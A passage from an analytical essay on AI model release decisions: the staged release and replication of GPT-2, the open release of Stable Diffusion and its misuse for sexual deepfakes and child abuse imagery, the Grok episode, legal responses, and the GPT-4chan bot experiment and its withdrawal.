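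OpenAI's main safety argument for publishing the full model was that detectors trained on larger models' output were more reliable, even though that output was harder to recognise. The argument is weaker than it looks, because in May OpenAI had already published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four model sizes at each setting, and researchers could train detectors on those without having the weights. The full release did help researchers study text from versions that adversaries had fine-tuned, which the samples could not be used for. But it also helped adversaries, who could now test text against OpenAI's published detector before posting it.

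OpenAI also looked for actual misuse and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing this and no instances of it. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. OpenAI had no way to watch what people did with downloaded copies, so the result rules out little more than conspicuous misuse of the smaller versions.

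### How long the withholding lasted

OpenAI had expected other groups to reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five that had done so. Several of them also limited their releases. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did not at first publish the large versions of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model.

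Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly ended the delay in June. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he trained a model the same size as GPT-2 on computers that Google lent him free of charge. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, and he invited people to try.

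OpenAI staff spoke with Leahy for an hour without changing his mind, but he changed it after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Leahy still agreed with most of his original case for release, according to the extracts in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion named after his post. But he now thought that GPT-2 itself mattered less than the habits researchers were forming. He believed that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then it had to be normal to delay a release for safety without being ridiculed or losing credit to a faster rival. If researchers punished caution whenever a concern proved mistaken, he argued, they would compete to take the fewest precautions.

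Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 mattered less than it first appeared to. With OpenAI's help, he found that the copy was much worse than the original. On the standard WikiText-2 test, it scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67, where a lower score means better prediction of the next word. In his *Addendum*, Leahy judged it no more dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still withheld it, because someone might have used it to build a better model more easily and because publishing it would have weakened his message. Some commenters called the gesture symbolic. He had left his training code online, along with a model slightly larger than the biggest that OpenAI had then released.

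Leahy shared his reasoning and listened to the people who disagreed, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues advise a lone agent to do about the unilateralist's curse. Two months later, just after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two other people published a full-size model anyway, which is the kind of outcome the curse describes. They were Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. They had adapted the code from Grover, and on most tests their model did about as well as GPT-2.

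The two people at Brown who reproduced GPT-2 had two reasons for publishing their model. First, they argued that if two beginners could reproduce GPT-2, many others could too, so OpenAI's strategy was not protecting anyone. Second, they argued that defenders needed large language models because these were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions but never got through, whereas OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately after he announced his plan. It is unclear whether a conversation would have changed the pair's decision.

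OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 limited access to a model of its kind for about six months, from the announcement in February to the release of OpenGPT-2 in August. OpenAI withheld the original for about ten more weeks, although anyone could by then download a comparable model.

Six months was still longer than the two-week delay of an open-weight model in 2026. How long a developer can keep a capability out of circulation depends on how much it publishes about its methods, how much a copy costs to train, and how many capable groups disagree with its decision to withhold. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper, and a university could afford to train a copy. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a better model in three hours for about $73, so the cost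 had fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. A developer that withholds weights can give people time to prepare, but it should not expect to keep the capability out of circulation permanently.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many people in the press and on Twitter called the decision a publicity stunt. That accusation is hard to test, and a decision that attracts attention can still be correct. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, made the more serious objection that OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-2 could do what the lab feared. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have published the model, but criticised the lab for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

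Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, had warned that models like GPT-2 could fill email and social media with plausible prose and drown out everyone else. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) did not claim to know whether release was right, but he set out the case for it because he thought that side had received too little careful thought.

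The fullest argument for release came from Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (Zhang, 2019), published in The Gradient, divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as the atom bomb, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, whereas people who know about Photoshop are fairly well protected because they stop trusting every photograph. Zhang classed GPT-2 as deceptive and concluded that the best defence against such technologies is to make their power as widely known as possible.

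This is a version of the argument from learning, and here too people can see a demonstration without having the weights. Zhang replied that few people outside the field read a laboratory's blog, while things built with open models reach a wide audience. But OpenAI's refusal brought this model far more press attention than language models usually received. The comparison with Photoshop also leaves out harms that don't depend on deception. Abusive messages hurt recipients even if they know a machine wrote them, and spam wastes people's time whether or not they believe it.

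Zhang's argument about the evidence was stronger. OpenAI had chosen its best samples, and even the most famous, a news story about unicorns, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He argued that nobody could directly use any of the published samples to cause harm. He also thought that secrecy would damage a field in which researchers build on one another's code and check one another's claims. But he accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous model if the developer committed to a release date. In February, OpenAI gave neither a release date nor a test that the model would have to pass.

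The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that the Photoshop comparison understated the change, because fake media was easier to make than ever and people relied more heavily than before on social media to find out what was true.

OpenAI's defence rested less on GPT-2 than on the models that would follow it. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and argued that AI researchers would eventually need agreed rules about publication, as biologists and security researchers already did. In *Import AI 375*, Jack Clark (2024), who worked on the release, recalls that OpenAI's researchers had seen performance rise steadily with size, so they considered GPT-2 with the larger systems they could build in mind. On this view, OpenAI was practising on a model that was probably safe so that it would have a procedure ready for an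 unsafe one.

Wanting a rehearsal is reasonable, but outsiders bear the burden now because of a forecast. Clark has since had doubts. Willison (2024) quotes him as calling it "a big problem" to justify present policy by imagined future risks of unknown severity. Clark also warned that governments seldom give up powers once they have them. This uses the argument from irreversibility against regulation, and it applies less to a laboratory's voluntary delay, which the laboratory can end at any time.

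OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, its next language model, although it had suggested that the staged release of GPT-2 was a rehearsal for later models. Instead, it sold access through a hosted service, an early case of what it later called iterative deployment.

### What one false alarm proves

Even if GPT-2 was harmless, OpenAI may have been right to delay it, and similar warnings may still deserve trust, depending on what the warning claimed. A developer might reasonably delay a model that has a 10% chance of doing serious harm. If its estimates are right, nine out of ten such models will turn out to be harmless, and delaying them will look unnecessary afterwards.

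One false alarm is weak evidence against a cautious forecaster, but a long run of them is quite strong evidence. Suppose a developer puts the risk of harm at 10%, and an observer thinks it equally likely that this estimate is right or that the true risk is 1%. A harmless outcome has a probability of 0.90 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. After seeing one, the observer should lower their confidence in the developer's estimate from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. After ten harmless outcomes in a row, it should be about 28%. If the developer had instead claimed a 90% risk, one harmless outcome would reduce the observer's confidence to about 9%.

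OpenAI gave no probability, but its language in February was tentative. The headlines about a model "too dangerous to release" made a stronger claim than OpenAI had, so the outcome discredits them much more than it discredits OpenAI's decision.

The stronger criticism of OpenAI is that the public at the time had to take the danger largely on trust, because the samples were often incoherent and most studies of misuse came after the announcement. But the delay was short and did fairly little harm, and OpenAI learned more during it, so waiting was defensible. Raising the alarm before gathering the evidence was less defensible, because people who feel misled once may ignore a later warning that has better support.

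GPT-2's harmlessness is also poor evidence about stronger models. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, and GPT-2 could lose track of how many horns a unicorn had. A warning about a model that can write a working cyberattack should be judged by tests of that model.

### Who paid for the delay

The partners learned most of what they reported about the full model while its weights were still private, including how credible readers found its text, how easily extremists could adapt it and how well software could recognise its output. OpenAI didn't need to publish the 1.5-billion-parameter version for this work, but it did need to give outsiders access.

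Releasing the smaller versions revealed what people would choose to do with them, which private testing might have missed. In February OpenAI had predicted writing assistants, chatbots, and better translation and speech recognition. By July an outside developer had built a tool on GPT-2 that completed lines of computer code, a use OpenAI had not predicted.

The delay mostly hurt researchers outside the four partner institutions. They had to work with a weaker model or spend time and computing power reproducing the full one, as Leahy and the Brown students did. The harm was modest because GPT-2 was not yet very useful. Withholding a model that hospitals or businesses rely on for nine months would do far more harm. If OpenAI's fears had been right and it had published everything in February, the harm would have fallen instead on people who received the scams or believed the false news, who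 had no say in the decision. OpenAI could use the full model throughout, so it had little to lose either way beyond the criticism.

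## Stable Diffusion and sexual images of real people and children

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI, a London start-up, released it for anyone to download on 22 August 2022. Image generators have since become useful in advertising, animation and architecture, but people have also used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real women and children. This misuse began before the official release, whereas OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 mostly did not come true.

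### Two weeks of restricted access

Stability AI first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) dates this to the week before 18 August, so the restricted stage lasted two weeks at most, compared with nine months for GPT-2. Somebody leaked the model before the public release, and ActuIA, an AI news site, reports that users of the message board 4chan made nude images with the leaked copy.

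The public release of Stable Diffusion included the weights and the code. As Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, "they released the whole thing". OpenAI, by contrast, offered its image generator, DALL-E 2, only as a hosted service. Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a good gaming computer, so no company could see what a user made at home.

It is less clear who decided on the release. In August 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced it as the company's own. But in a 2024 document, Stability AI attributes version 1.0 to CompVis, a research team at LMU Munich, and version 1.5 to Runway, another company. It says it has controlled development exclusively since version 2.0, in late 2022. The two accounts are compatible, because several organisations worked on the model, but they leave a person harmed with an early version unsure whom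 to blame.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters, who used the chat service Discord to discuss when a release would be safe. A column in the Taipei Times (2022) gave him some credit for this. But most of the people on Discord were waiting to use the model, and there was no similar forum for people whom strangers might use it to depict.

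### A filter that users could switch off

Stable Diffusion came with a licence and a filter. The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), bans illegal uses and makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Its preamble acknowledges concerns about misuse. The licence gives the developer grounds to object to prohibited uses, but the developer has to find out about them first.

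According to Stability AI, the filter removed outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". This would spare someone who asked for a beach scene from seeing unwanted nudity, but it would not protect a person whose colleague wanted a sexual image of them. Stability AI said users could readily adjust the filter's settings, and ActuIA notes that they could also disable it.

### Mostaque's case for open release

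Rao's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI*, a magazine profile from late 2022, compares the model's release to either opening Pandora's box or Prometheus giving people fire, which burns down the occasional house but warms and lights all the others. Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager, was betting on the second outcome. He had several reasons for publishing the model, but he mainly wanted to make sure that nobody would own it, and he asked whether people really wanted such a powerful technology in the hands of the big technology companies.

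He also wanted to reach people those companies neglected. He told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that within ten years everyone in countries such as India and Thailand would use image generators, most likely his company's models instead of "gated" private ones. On the New York Times podcast *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022), he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression". He believed that people are happier creating things than consuming them.

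When journalists asked about pornography and fake images of real people, he replied that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". That is probably true, but the percentage is a poor measure of the harm. A small share of a very large number of users is still a lot of people, and each of them can make as many images as they like.

Mostaque's concern about concentrated power deserves weight for the reasons given earlier about withholding. The model spread widely, and Stability AI's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* claims more than 100 million downloads of the company's models. The company also had a financial interest in being open. It announced $101 million in funding within two months of the release, and Mostaque told Rao that its supercomputer cost $5 million a month.

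### Warnings within a month

On 22 September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, asked the White House's national security adviser and its science office to act against the release. In her letter, archived by Vote Smart, she wrote that Stability AI "knew or should have known that Stable Diffusion would be misused". She reported that people had already used it to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography depicting real people. She also objected that Mostaque had told users who wanted to make offensive pictures to do so on their own computers once the model was out.

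Most importantly, she considered it "both plausible and probable" that people had used the model at home to make pornographic images of real people under 18, and had thereby created a market for such images. She added that nobody could know how many there were, because the model was open. She called the filter easy to bypass and asked the government to consider export controls, which already covered some other technical information with both civilian and dangerous uses. Such controls might have affected the next model, but Stable Diffusion had already been out for a month.

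The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a reply to Eshoo, treated her alarm as an overreaction. Some scepticism was fair, since Eshoo had little direct evidence about children when she wrote, but within a year investigators had found thousands of the images she predicted.

The Taipei Times column warned in August that use of the model would be "largely unpoliced", but it also argued that if Stability AI had not released such a tool, someone else would have. This replaceability argument is hard to reconcile with Mostaque's account. He told Rao that only the big technology companies and well-funded entrepreneurs like him could build these models, and OpenAI offered its generator only through a filtered service. If Mostaque was right, few others were both able and willing to publish an equivalent model that summer. However, he had spent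 only about $600,000 of his own money on computers for the launch, which other organisations could have raised. Stability AI probably made open image generation available sooner than it otherwise would have been, though how much sooner is unknown.

### Why version 2 could not replace version 1

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 without the ability to produce nudity. Mostaque said the main purpose was to reduce the chance of people using the model to portray children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that he told critics that none of them had explained why it would make sense to publish a model that included both sexual content and images of children.

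That is a good argument, and it applies equally to the model released in August. It does not depend on what users had done in the meantime, so the developers could have reached the same conclusion before the first release.

Users complained that the new model drew people badly, because the filter on its training data had removed many harmless pictures of people along with the sexual ones. Stability AI loosened the filter about a week later in version 2.1. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4o, Stability AI could not make people who already had version 1 switch to the corrected model, and those who wanted sexual images had no reason to.

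In October 2023, *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quoted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online abuse, as saying that the older, unfiltered versions of Stable Diffusion were "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for people making explicit images of children. Version 1.5 later disappeared from its original hosting page, but copies remained on private computers.

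### What the Oxford study counted

The most reliable figures linking open-weight models to fake images of real people come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study. The study covers variants, which are versions of an image model that someone has fine-tuned and shared. Many are made to reproduce one person's likeness. The researchers used the variants' names, tags, descriptions and download figures, and for ethical reasons they generated no images.

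They first collected every variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Despite the tag, some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single variant, while one had shared 975.

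Hawkins and his co-authors then labelled by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They found 2,083 variants meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these depicted women. They found no sign in the descriptions that anyone had consented.

Download counts are again a poor measure of use, and the number of women harmed could be well above or below the number of variants. Not every variant was meant for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai set "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people. The ban applied to the pictures that advertised a variant on the site, not to what the variant could make once downloaded.

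Civitai enforced a stricter rule on children with some success. The Oxford researchers found no variants there for making photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make abuse images. Hosting sites can therefore do some of the enforcement that a developer of open weights cannot, by making such models harder to find. People can still exchange them in private, where the researchers could not look.

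The release of Flux suggests that developers learned little from Stable Diffusion. Flux came out two years later, when the misuse was common knowledge, yet new variants depicting real people appeared faster than after Stable Diffusion's release. In the hand-labelled sample, 29% of Flux variants depicted identifiable people, compared with 7.3% of Stable Diffusion variants. The comparison is imperfect because Stable Diffusion had more time to attract other uses. Still, Hawkins and colleagues counted about 720,000 downloads of Flux variants depicting real people on Civitai within five months, almost as many as the 760,000 for Stable Diffusion variants of this kind over a much longer period.

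### Counts of child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them taken down. Its analysts first noticed AI-generated ones in the spring of 2023. The foundation has since published several counts, which cover different things.

| Period | What the analysts counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Illegal AI images on one dark-web forum | 2,978, out of 11,108 examined |
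| 9 March to 7 April 2024 | AI abuse images and videos on a dark-web forum | 3,512 |
| 2024 | AI abuse images and videos from all the analysts' work | About 7,000, including 13 videos |
| 2025 | The same | 8,029, including 3,443 videos |
| January to June 2026 | AI abuse images only, without videos | 6,310 |

The 2023 figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Threat of AI-generated content* (2023), which reports that 2,562 of the illegal images were realistic enough for British law to treat them as photographs. The foundation's *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024) gives the second forum count, and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* covers 2024 and 2025. The latest figure comes from The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

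The foundation found more AI abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when there were just over 4,500. This comparison makes the trend look steeper than it was, because the number of still images had fallen by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and the foundation's analysts think that people making this material may have moved from pictures to video. The rise in 2026 is still sharp, but the half-year figure is close to the full-year figure for 2024.

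These numbers do not measure how much of this material exists, because the totals depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them. Nor do they show how many different children appear in it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes large sets of images that all show the same child. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that AI-generated material is still a small proportion of all the abuse imagery its analysts handle. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images they assessed in 2025.

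### How much of this involves open models

The foundation does not record which software produced an image, so nobody can divide its totals between open and closed models. The case against open models therefore depends on investigators' judgement. CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023) quotes Dan Sexton, the foundation's chief technology officer, as saying that analysts believed the material came from open-source software that offenders had downloaded, modified and run on their own computers. He called this "a much harder problem to fix". His view agrees with that of Thiel, who worked for a separate organisation. The foundation's analysts say that new open-source video models immediately became popular with offenders in 2025 and may help to explain that year's rise in videos.

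Popularity alone could explain part of this. Stability AI told the Senate that its models produced up to 80% of all AI-generated images, so they should be common among abusive images too. But Sexton also told O'Brien and Hadero that companies with closed models, such as OpenAI, appeared to have been more successful at blocking misuse. If a hosted service refuses an offender's request, the offender has a strong reason to choose a model that runs at home. The link to open models is therefore well supported for still images in 2023, but more tentative for the later totals, especially for video.

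Some of the most worrying figures have no clear link to open weights. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get intimate images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Surveys that Hawkins and his co-authors cite found that 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many of these pictures probably come from "nudifying" apps, which alter a photograph to make the person in it look naked. Some of these apps might use open-weight models, but it is impossible to tell from a count of victims.

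### Survivors whose old images came back

The harm to people who suffered abuse as children is easier to trace. Some offenders collect images of particular victims and have fine-tuned image models on those collections. The Internet Watch Foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024) describes a young woman it calls Olivia. Police rescued her in 2013, when she was about eight. Photographs and videos of her abuse had circulated for years despite efforts by the foundation's analysts to remove them. In 2024 the analysts found a free, downloadable model made to create new images of her. One forum user had shared links to similar models of 128 named victims.

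A photograph of abuse can spread without limit but records a single event, whereas a model can keep producing new images of the same person as she grows up. Survivors had already told the foundation how much they suffered from knowing the old images were circulating, and many feared being recognised.

Public awareness, which Hugh Zhang considered the best defence against deceptive technology, does little for survivors such as Olivia. The foundation reports that some offenders now even use it as an excuse, claiming that genuine evidence of abuse came from an AI model and shows no real child.

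### What open training data revealed

Stable Diffusion was trained on more than two billion images listed in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to pictures on the web. LAION, the organisation that compiled it, received funding from Stability AI. LAION warned users that it had not curated the data and could not rule out harmful content. Researchers at Stanford later found thousands of instances of child sexual abuse imagery in the dataset, according to CameraForensics' *The dark reality of Stable Diffusion* (2024). At least the early versions of Stable Diffusion may therefore have been trained partly on photographs of real abuse.

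This discovery is evidence in favour of openness. The Stanford researchers could examine LAION-5B because it was public. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*, which examined part of the training data in 2022, contrasts this with DALL-E 2, whose training data OpenAI had not released. Outsiders cannot check whether a closed developer's training images contain the same kind of material. If a closed model has had no similar scandal, its developer might have filtered the data well, or outsiders might just not have looked. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* similarly argues that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood".

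But the Stanford researchers needed the dataset, which a developer can publish or share without publishing the weights. The developer could also let a child-protection organisation search the data before training begins, when removing the images can still prevent the model from learning from them. In this case the search came more than a year after the release, and the models that might have learned from those images had already been released. Publishing the dataset also carried risks, because it gave anyone who downloaded it links to illegal pictures.

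### The Grok comparison

Closed models can also produce sexual images on a large scale. Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. xAI limited the feature within weeks.

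The company could do this because it ran Grok as a hosted service, and Apple had influence because xAI wanted to stay in its store. Neither form of control works on a copy of Stable Diffusion on someone's laptop. If xAI kept records of the requests, an investigator or a court could also find out how many images Grok produced and who asked for them, whereas Eshoo wrote that the number of images made with Stable Diffusion is unknowable.

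The Grok case also shows the limits of control over a model. xAI could have blocked these images from the start, but did so only after the harm had become a public scandal. A chatbot that anyone can use from a phone may also reach far more careless users than a model that people have to install. Limiting the feature stopped new images but did not remove those already in circulation. The victims at least had the relief of knowing that this source had become harder to use.

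### How long the law took

AI-generated pictures of child abuse were already illegal in Britain in 2023. A 1978 law bans realistic imitations of photographs, and a 2009 law bans drawings and cartoons. In July 2024 the foundation's analysts could have a picture of Olivia removed as illegal, but it was still legal to own the model that produced it. The government introduced a new offence in February 2025, and The Free Press Journal reports that it is now illegal to adapt a model to create abuse material or to distribute such a model. Developing one can bring up to five years in prison.

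| Date | Response | Time since the release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A South Korean court imprisons a man for making 360 abuse images with AI | 1 year 1 month |
| February 2025 | The UK government proposes an offence for tools that make abuse images | 2 years 6 months |
| May 2025 | The US Take It Down Act becomes law | 2 years 9 months |
| December 2026 | The new EU prohibition begins to apply | 4 years 3 months |

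O'Brien and Hadero described the South Korean case, in which a man was sentenced to two and a half years, as the first of its kind. They did not name the software he used.

Protection for adults came later. When Hawkins and his co-authors wrote, Britain banned sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, and the United States had no federal ban on making them. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act mainly covers publication, so a person who makes such images and keeps them private does not break it.

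In March 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) asked lawmakers to make AI-generated abuse images a crime throughout the EU, because some member states had not yet done so. A separate change to the EU's AI rules adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

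Most of these laws apply to people who make or share the images, or who build tools to make them. They largely don't apply to developers of general image models. They are also hard to enforce against someone working in private. "You can't regulate what people are doing on their computers", Sexton said in 2023. The British offence covering tools may help by giving police grounds to act against someone who owns a model of a known victim, even if they find no images. It is too early to tell how much it will help, and the counts for the first half of 2026 show no decline.

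### Whether anyone needed the release to learn this

Supporters of the argument from learning can fairly say that legislators acted only after people had suffered. Eshoo's letter produced no federal law. The UK proposed to outlaw the tools after the foundation had found models of named children and campaigned for a ban. This is good evidence for their premise that governments seldom prepare for a danger before someone demonstrates it.

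It is much weaker evidence that anyone had to publish the weights. Developers already knew about the danger. Before the public release, ETCentric noted that DALL-E 2 had filters against images of public figures and Stable Diffusion did not. Mostaque's reason for changing version 2 required only knowing what was in the training data. If politicians needed a demonstration with real victims, the Grok episode suggests that a badly guarded closed service can also provide one, and that its developer can then stop the abuse.

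Testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children is difficult because making such an image is a crime, even if the purpose is safety. The foundation reports that the UK government plans to let designated bodies run these tests, but regrets that companies would still have no legal duty to test before a release. Such tests would have been useful in 2022, although Stability AI could have inspected the training data and removed the sexual content without them.

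People learned things from the release that laboratory tests could not have shown, such as that one person would upload 975 variants and that offenders would organise models by victim. Investigators can use this knowledge to find offenders, and hosting sites can use it to write better rules. But much of it is about how people misuse downloadable models, and it would have been less necessary if the first such model had been harder to misuse.

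### Who paid while society learned

The benefits went to people who had chosen to take part. Stability AI raised $101 million, artists and software developers got a powerful free tool, and Lensa, a portrait app built on Stable Diffusion, reportedly earned over $1 million a day soon after launch. The people who made deepfake variants earned very little, so taking away their profits would not deter them. On Civitai, tips for the variants in the Oxford study totaled roughly $1,500.

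The harm fell mostly on women and girls who had no part in the release and often could not know which model someone had used. Some were survivors of abuse, whom van de Poel's conditions would either exclude from such an experiment or give extra protection. Their old photographs made them easier targets. The analysts and police who work on these cases are also affected. They have to examine thousands of artificial images, and searching for children who do not exist leaves them less time to search for real ones.

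Families are now adapting as well. The IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency encourage parents not to post pictures of their children publicly, and to make their accounts private or share photographs only with close friends. This advice is sensible, and it is the kind of adaptation that the argument from learning predicts. But it cannot help children whose pictures are already online, and it means that parents who have never used an image generator are giving up the ordinary practice of posting pictures of their children because other people have one.

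## Three attempts to withdraw a released model

When Stability AI published a safer version of Stable Diffusion, people could keep using the old one. Other companies have tried to withdraw released models. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that imitated hateful posts. Meta sent takedown requests for its leaked LLaMA model in March 2023, and Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. Copies of all three models survived, though the removals may still have had some effect.

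### GPT-4chan and the four days before the gate

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, spent about three months making a language model that wrote like the users of /pol/, a board on the website 4chan known for racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on a public dataset of over 134 million posts from the board, according to *Automated Trolling*, an academic article on the case. He didn't need anyone's permission to use the model or the data because both were open.

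He then let bots running the model post on the board as if they were people. Andrey Kurenkov, who reconstructed the episode for The Gradient, reports that the bots made more than 30,000 posts over a few days, about half of them within 24 hours. Kilcher said his bots wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Users realized they were dealing with a bot mainly because it posted so often and in so many threads.

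On 3 June 2022 Kilcher revealed the experiment in a video and published the model on Hugging Face. The company at first decided to keep it. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, chief executive Clément Delangue said the page carried clear warnings and the company had switched off the box where visitors could try the model. He thought the model might help researchers study the parts of the web that other language models learn from. One user replied that a web page producing one answer at a time was the smaller risk, since anyone with the weights could generate posts in bulk.

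On 7 June Hugging Face rushed out a "gate", a feature for restricting access to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled the download altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the gate was not ready, and an employee later said the company should probably have asked him to wait. Waiting a few days would have inconvenienced Kilcher very little and might have prevented most of those downloads.

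The Internet Archive's entry for *GPT-4chan Model* (2022) is dated 7 June, the day the gate went live. When a researcher complained in the discussion that the model would no longer load, another user replied with a link to that copy. Others shared links on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. A determined user could therefore still get the model by asking once on a public forum. By early 2025 Hugging Face itself was hosting a new model trained on 4chan posts, v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*.

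### Kilcher's defence and the open letter

Kilcher called the project a prank. The AI Incident Database quotes him saying that "nobody on 4chan was even a bit hurt by this". He also challenged his critics to name a concrete harm that someone could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words, and Fortune (2022) reports that he complained they ignored the question.

This argument about marginal risk has some force. Kilcher had not published the code for his bots, and most websites make automated posting harder than 4chan does. Kurenkov replied that a ready-made model saves work for someone who can program but knows little about AI, and that a lack of documented harm a few days after a release proves almost nothing. The extra risk was probably small, though nobody could observe what the 1,400 downloaders did with the model.

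GPT-4chan also slightly outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kilcher presented this as a scientific result, and Delangue gave it as one reason for keeping the model. Kurenkov showed that it meant little, because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions. They had absorbed the misconceptions, so a model that forgot some of what it had learned and guessed more often would score higher. He argued that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised the score even more. In the part of the test where models write their own answers, an irrelevant but true reply counts as truthful, which may also have helped GPT-4chan, since its replies were often off topic.

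On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it. They objected that Kilcher had posted tens of thousands of hateful messages without saying that a bot wrote them, on a board linked to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before.

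So their main complaint was about the experiment, which Kilcher could have carried out without publishing anything, because the bots ran on his own copy of the model. He could also have let researchers study the model without deploying the bots, and limited access by asking people to email him, as he did with his records of the bots' conversations.

### Whether 4chan's users could fairly be subjects

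The demonstration showed that one person could flood a forum with passable text, and that the forum's users would notice the pace of the posts before they noticed anything wrong with the writing. Kurenkov observed that even after 4chan's users had identified a bot, they did not bring up language models as an explanation. Hugging Face was already developing a tool for restricting downloads, and finished it sooner because of the scandal. All of this supports the argument from learning, though only the tool's earlier completion depended on publishing the weights.

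Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. She wrote that many of 4chan's users are teenagers and that Kilcher had exposed them to hateful text without their knowledge, on a site with a known risk of radicalisation. She proposed using the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants register, describe their project and sign an agreement.

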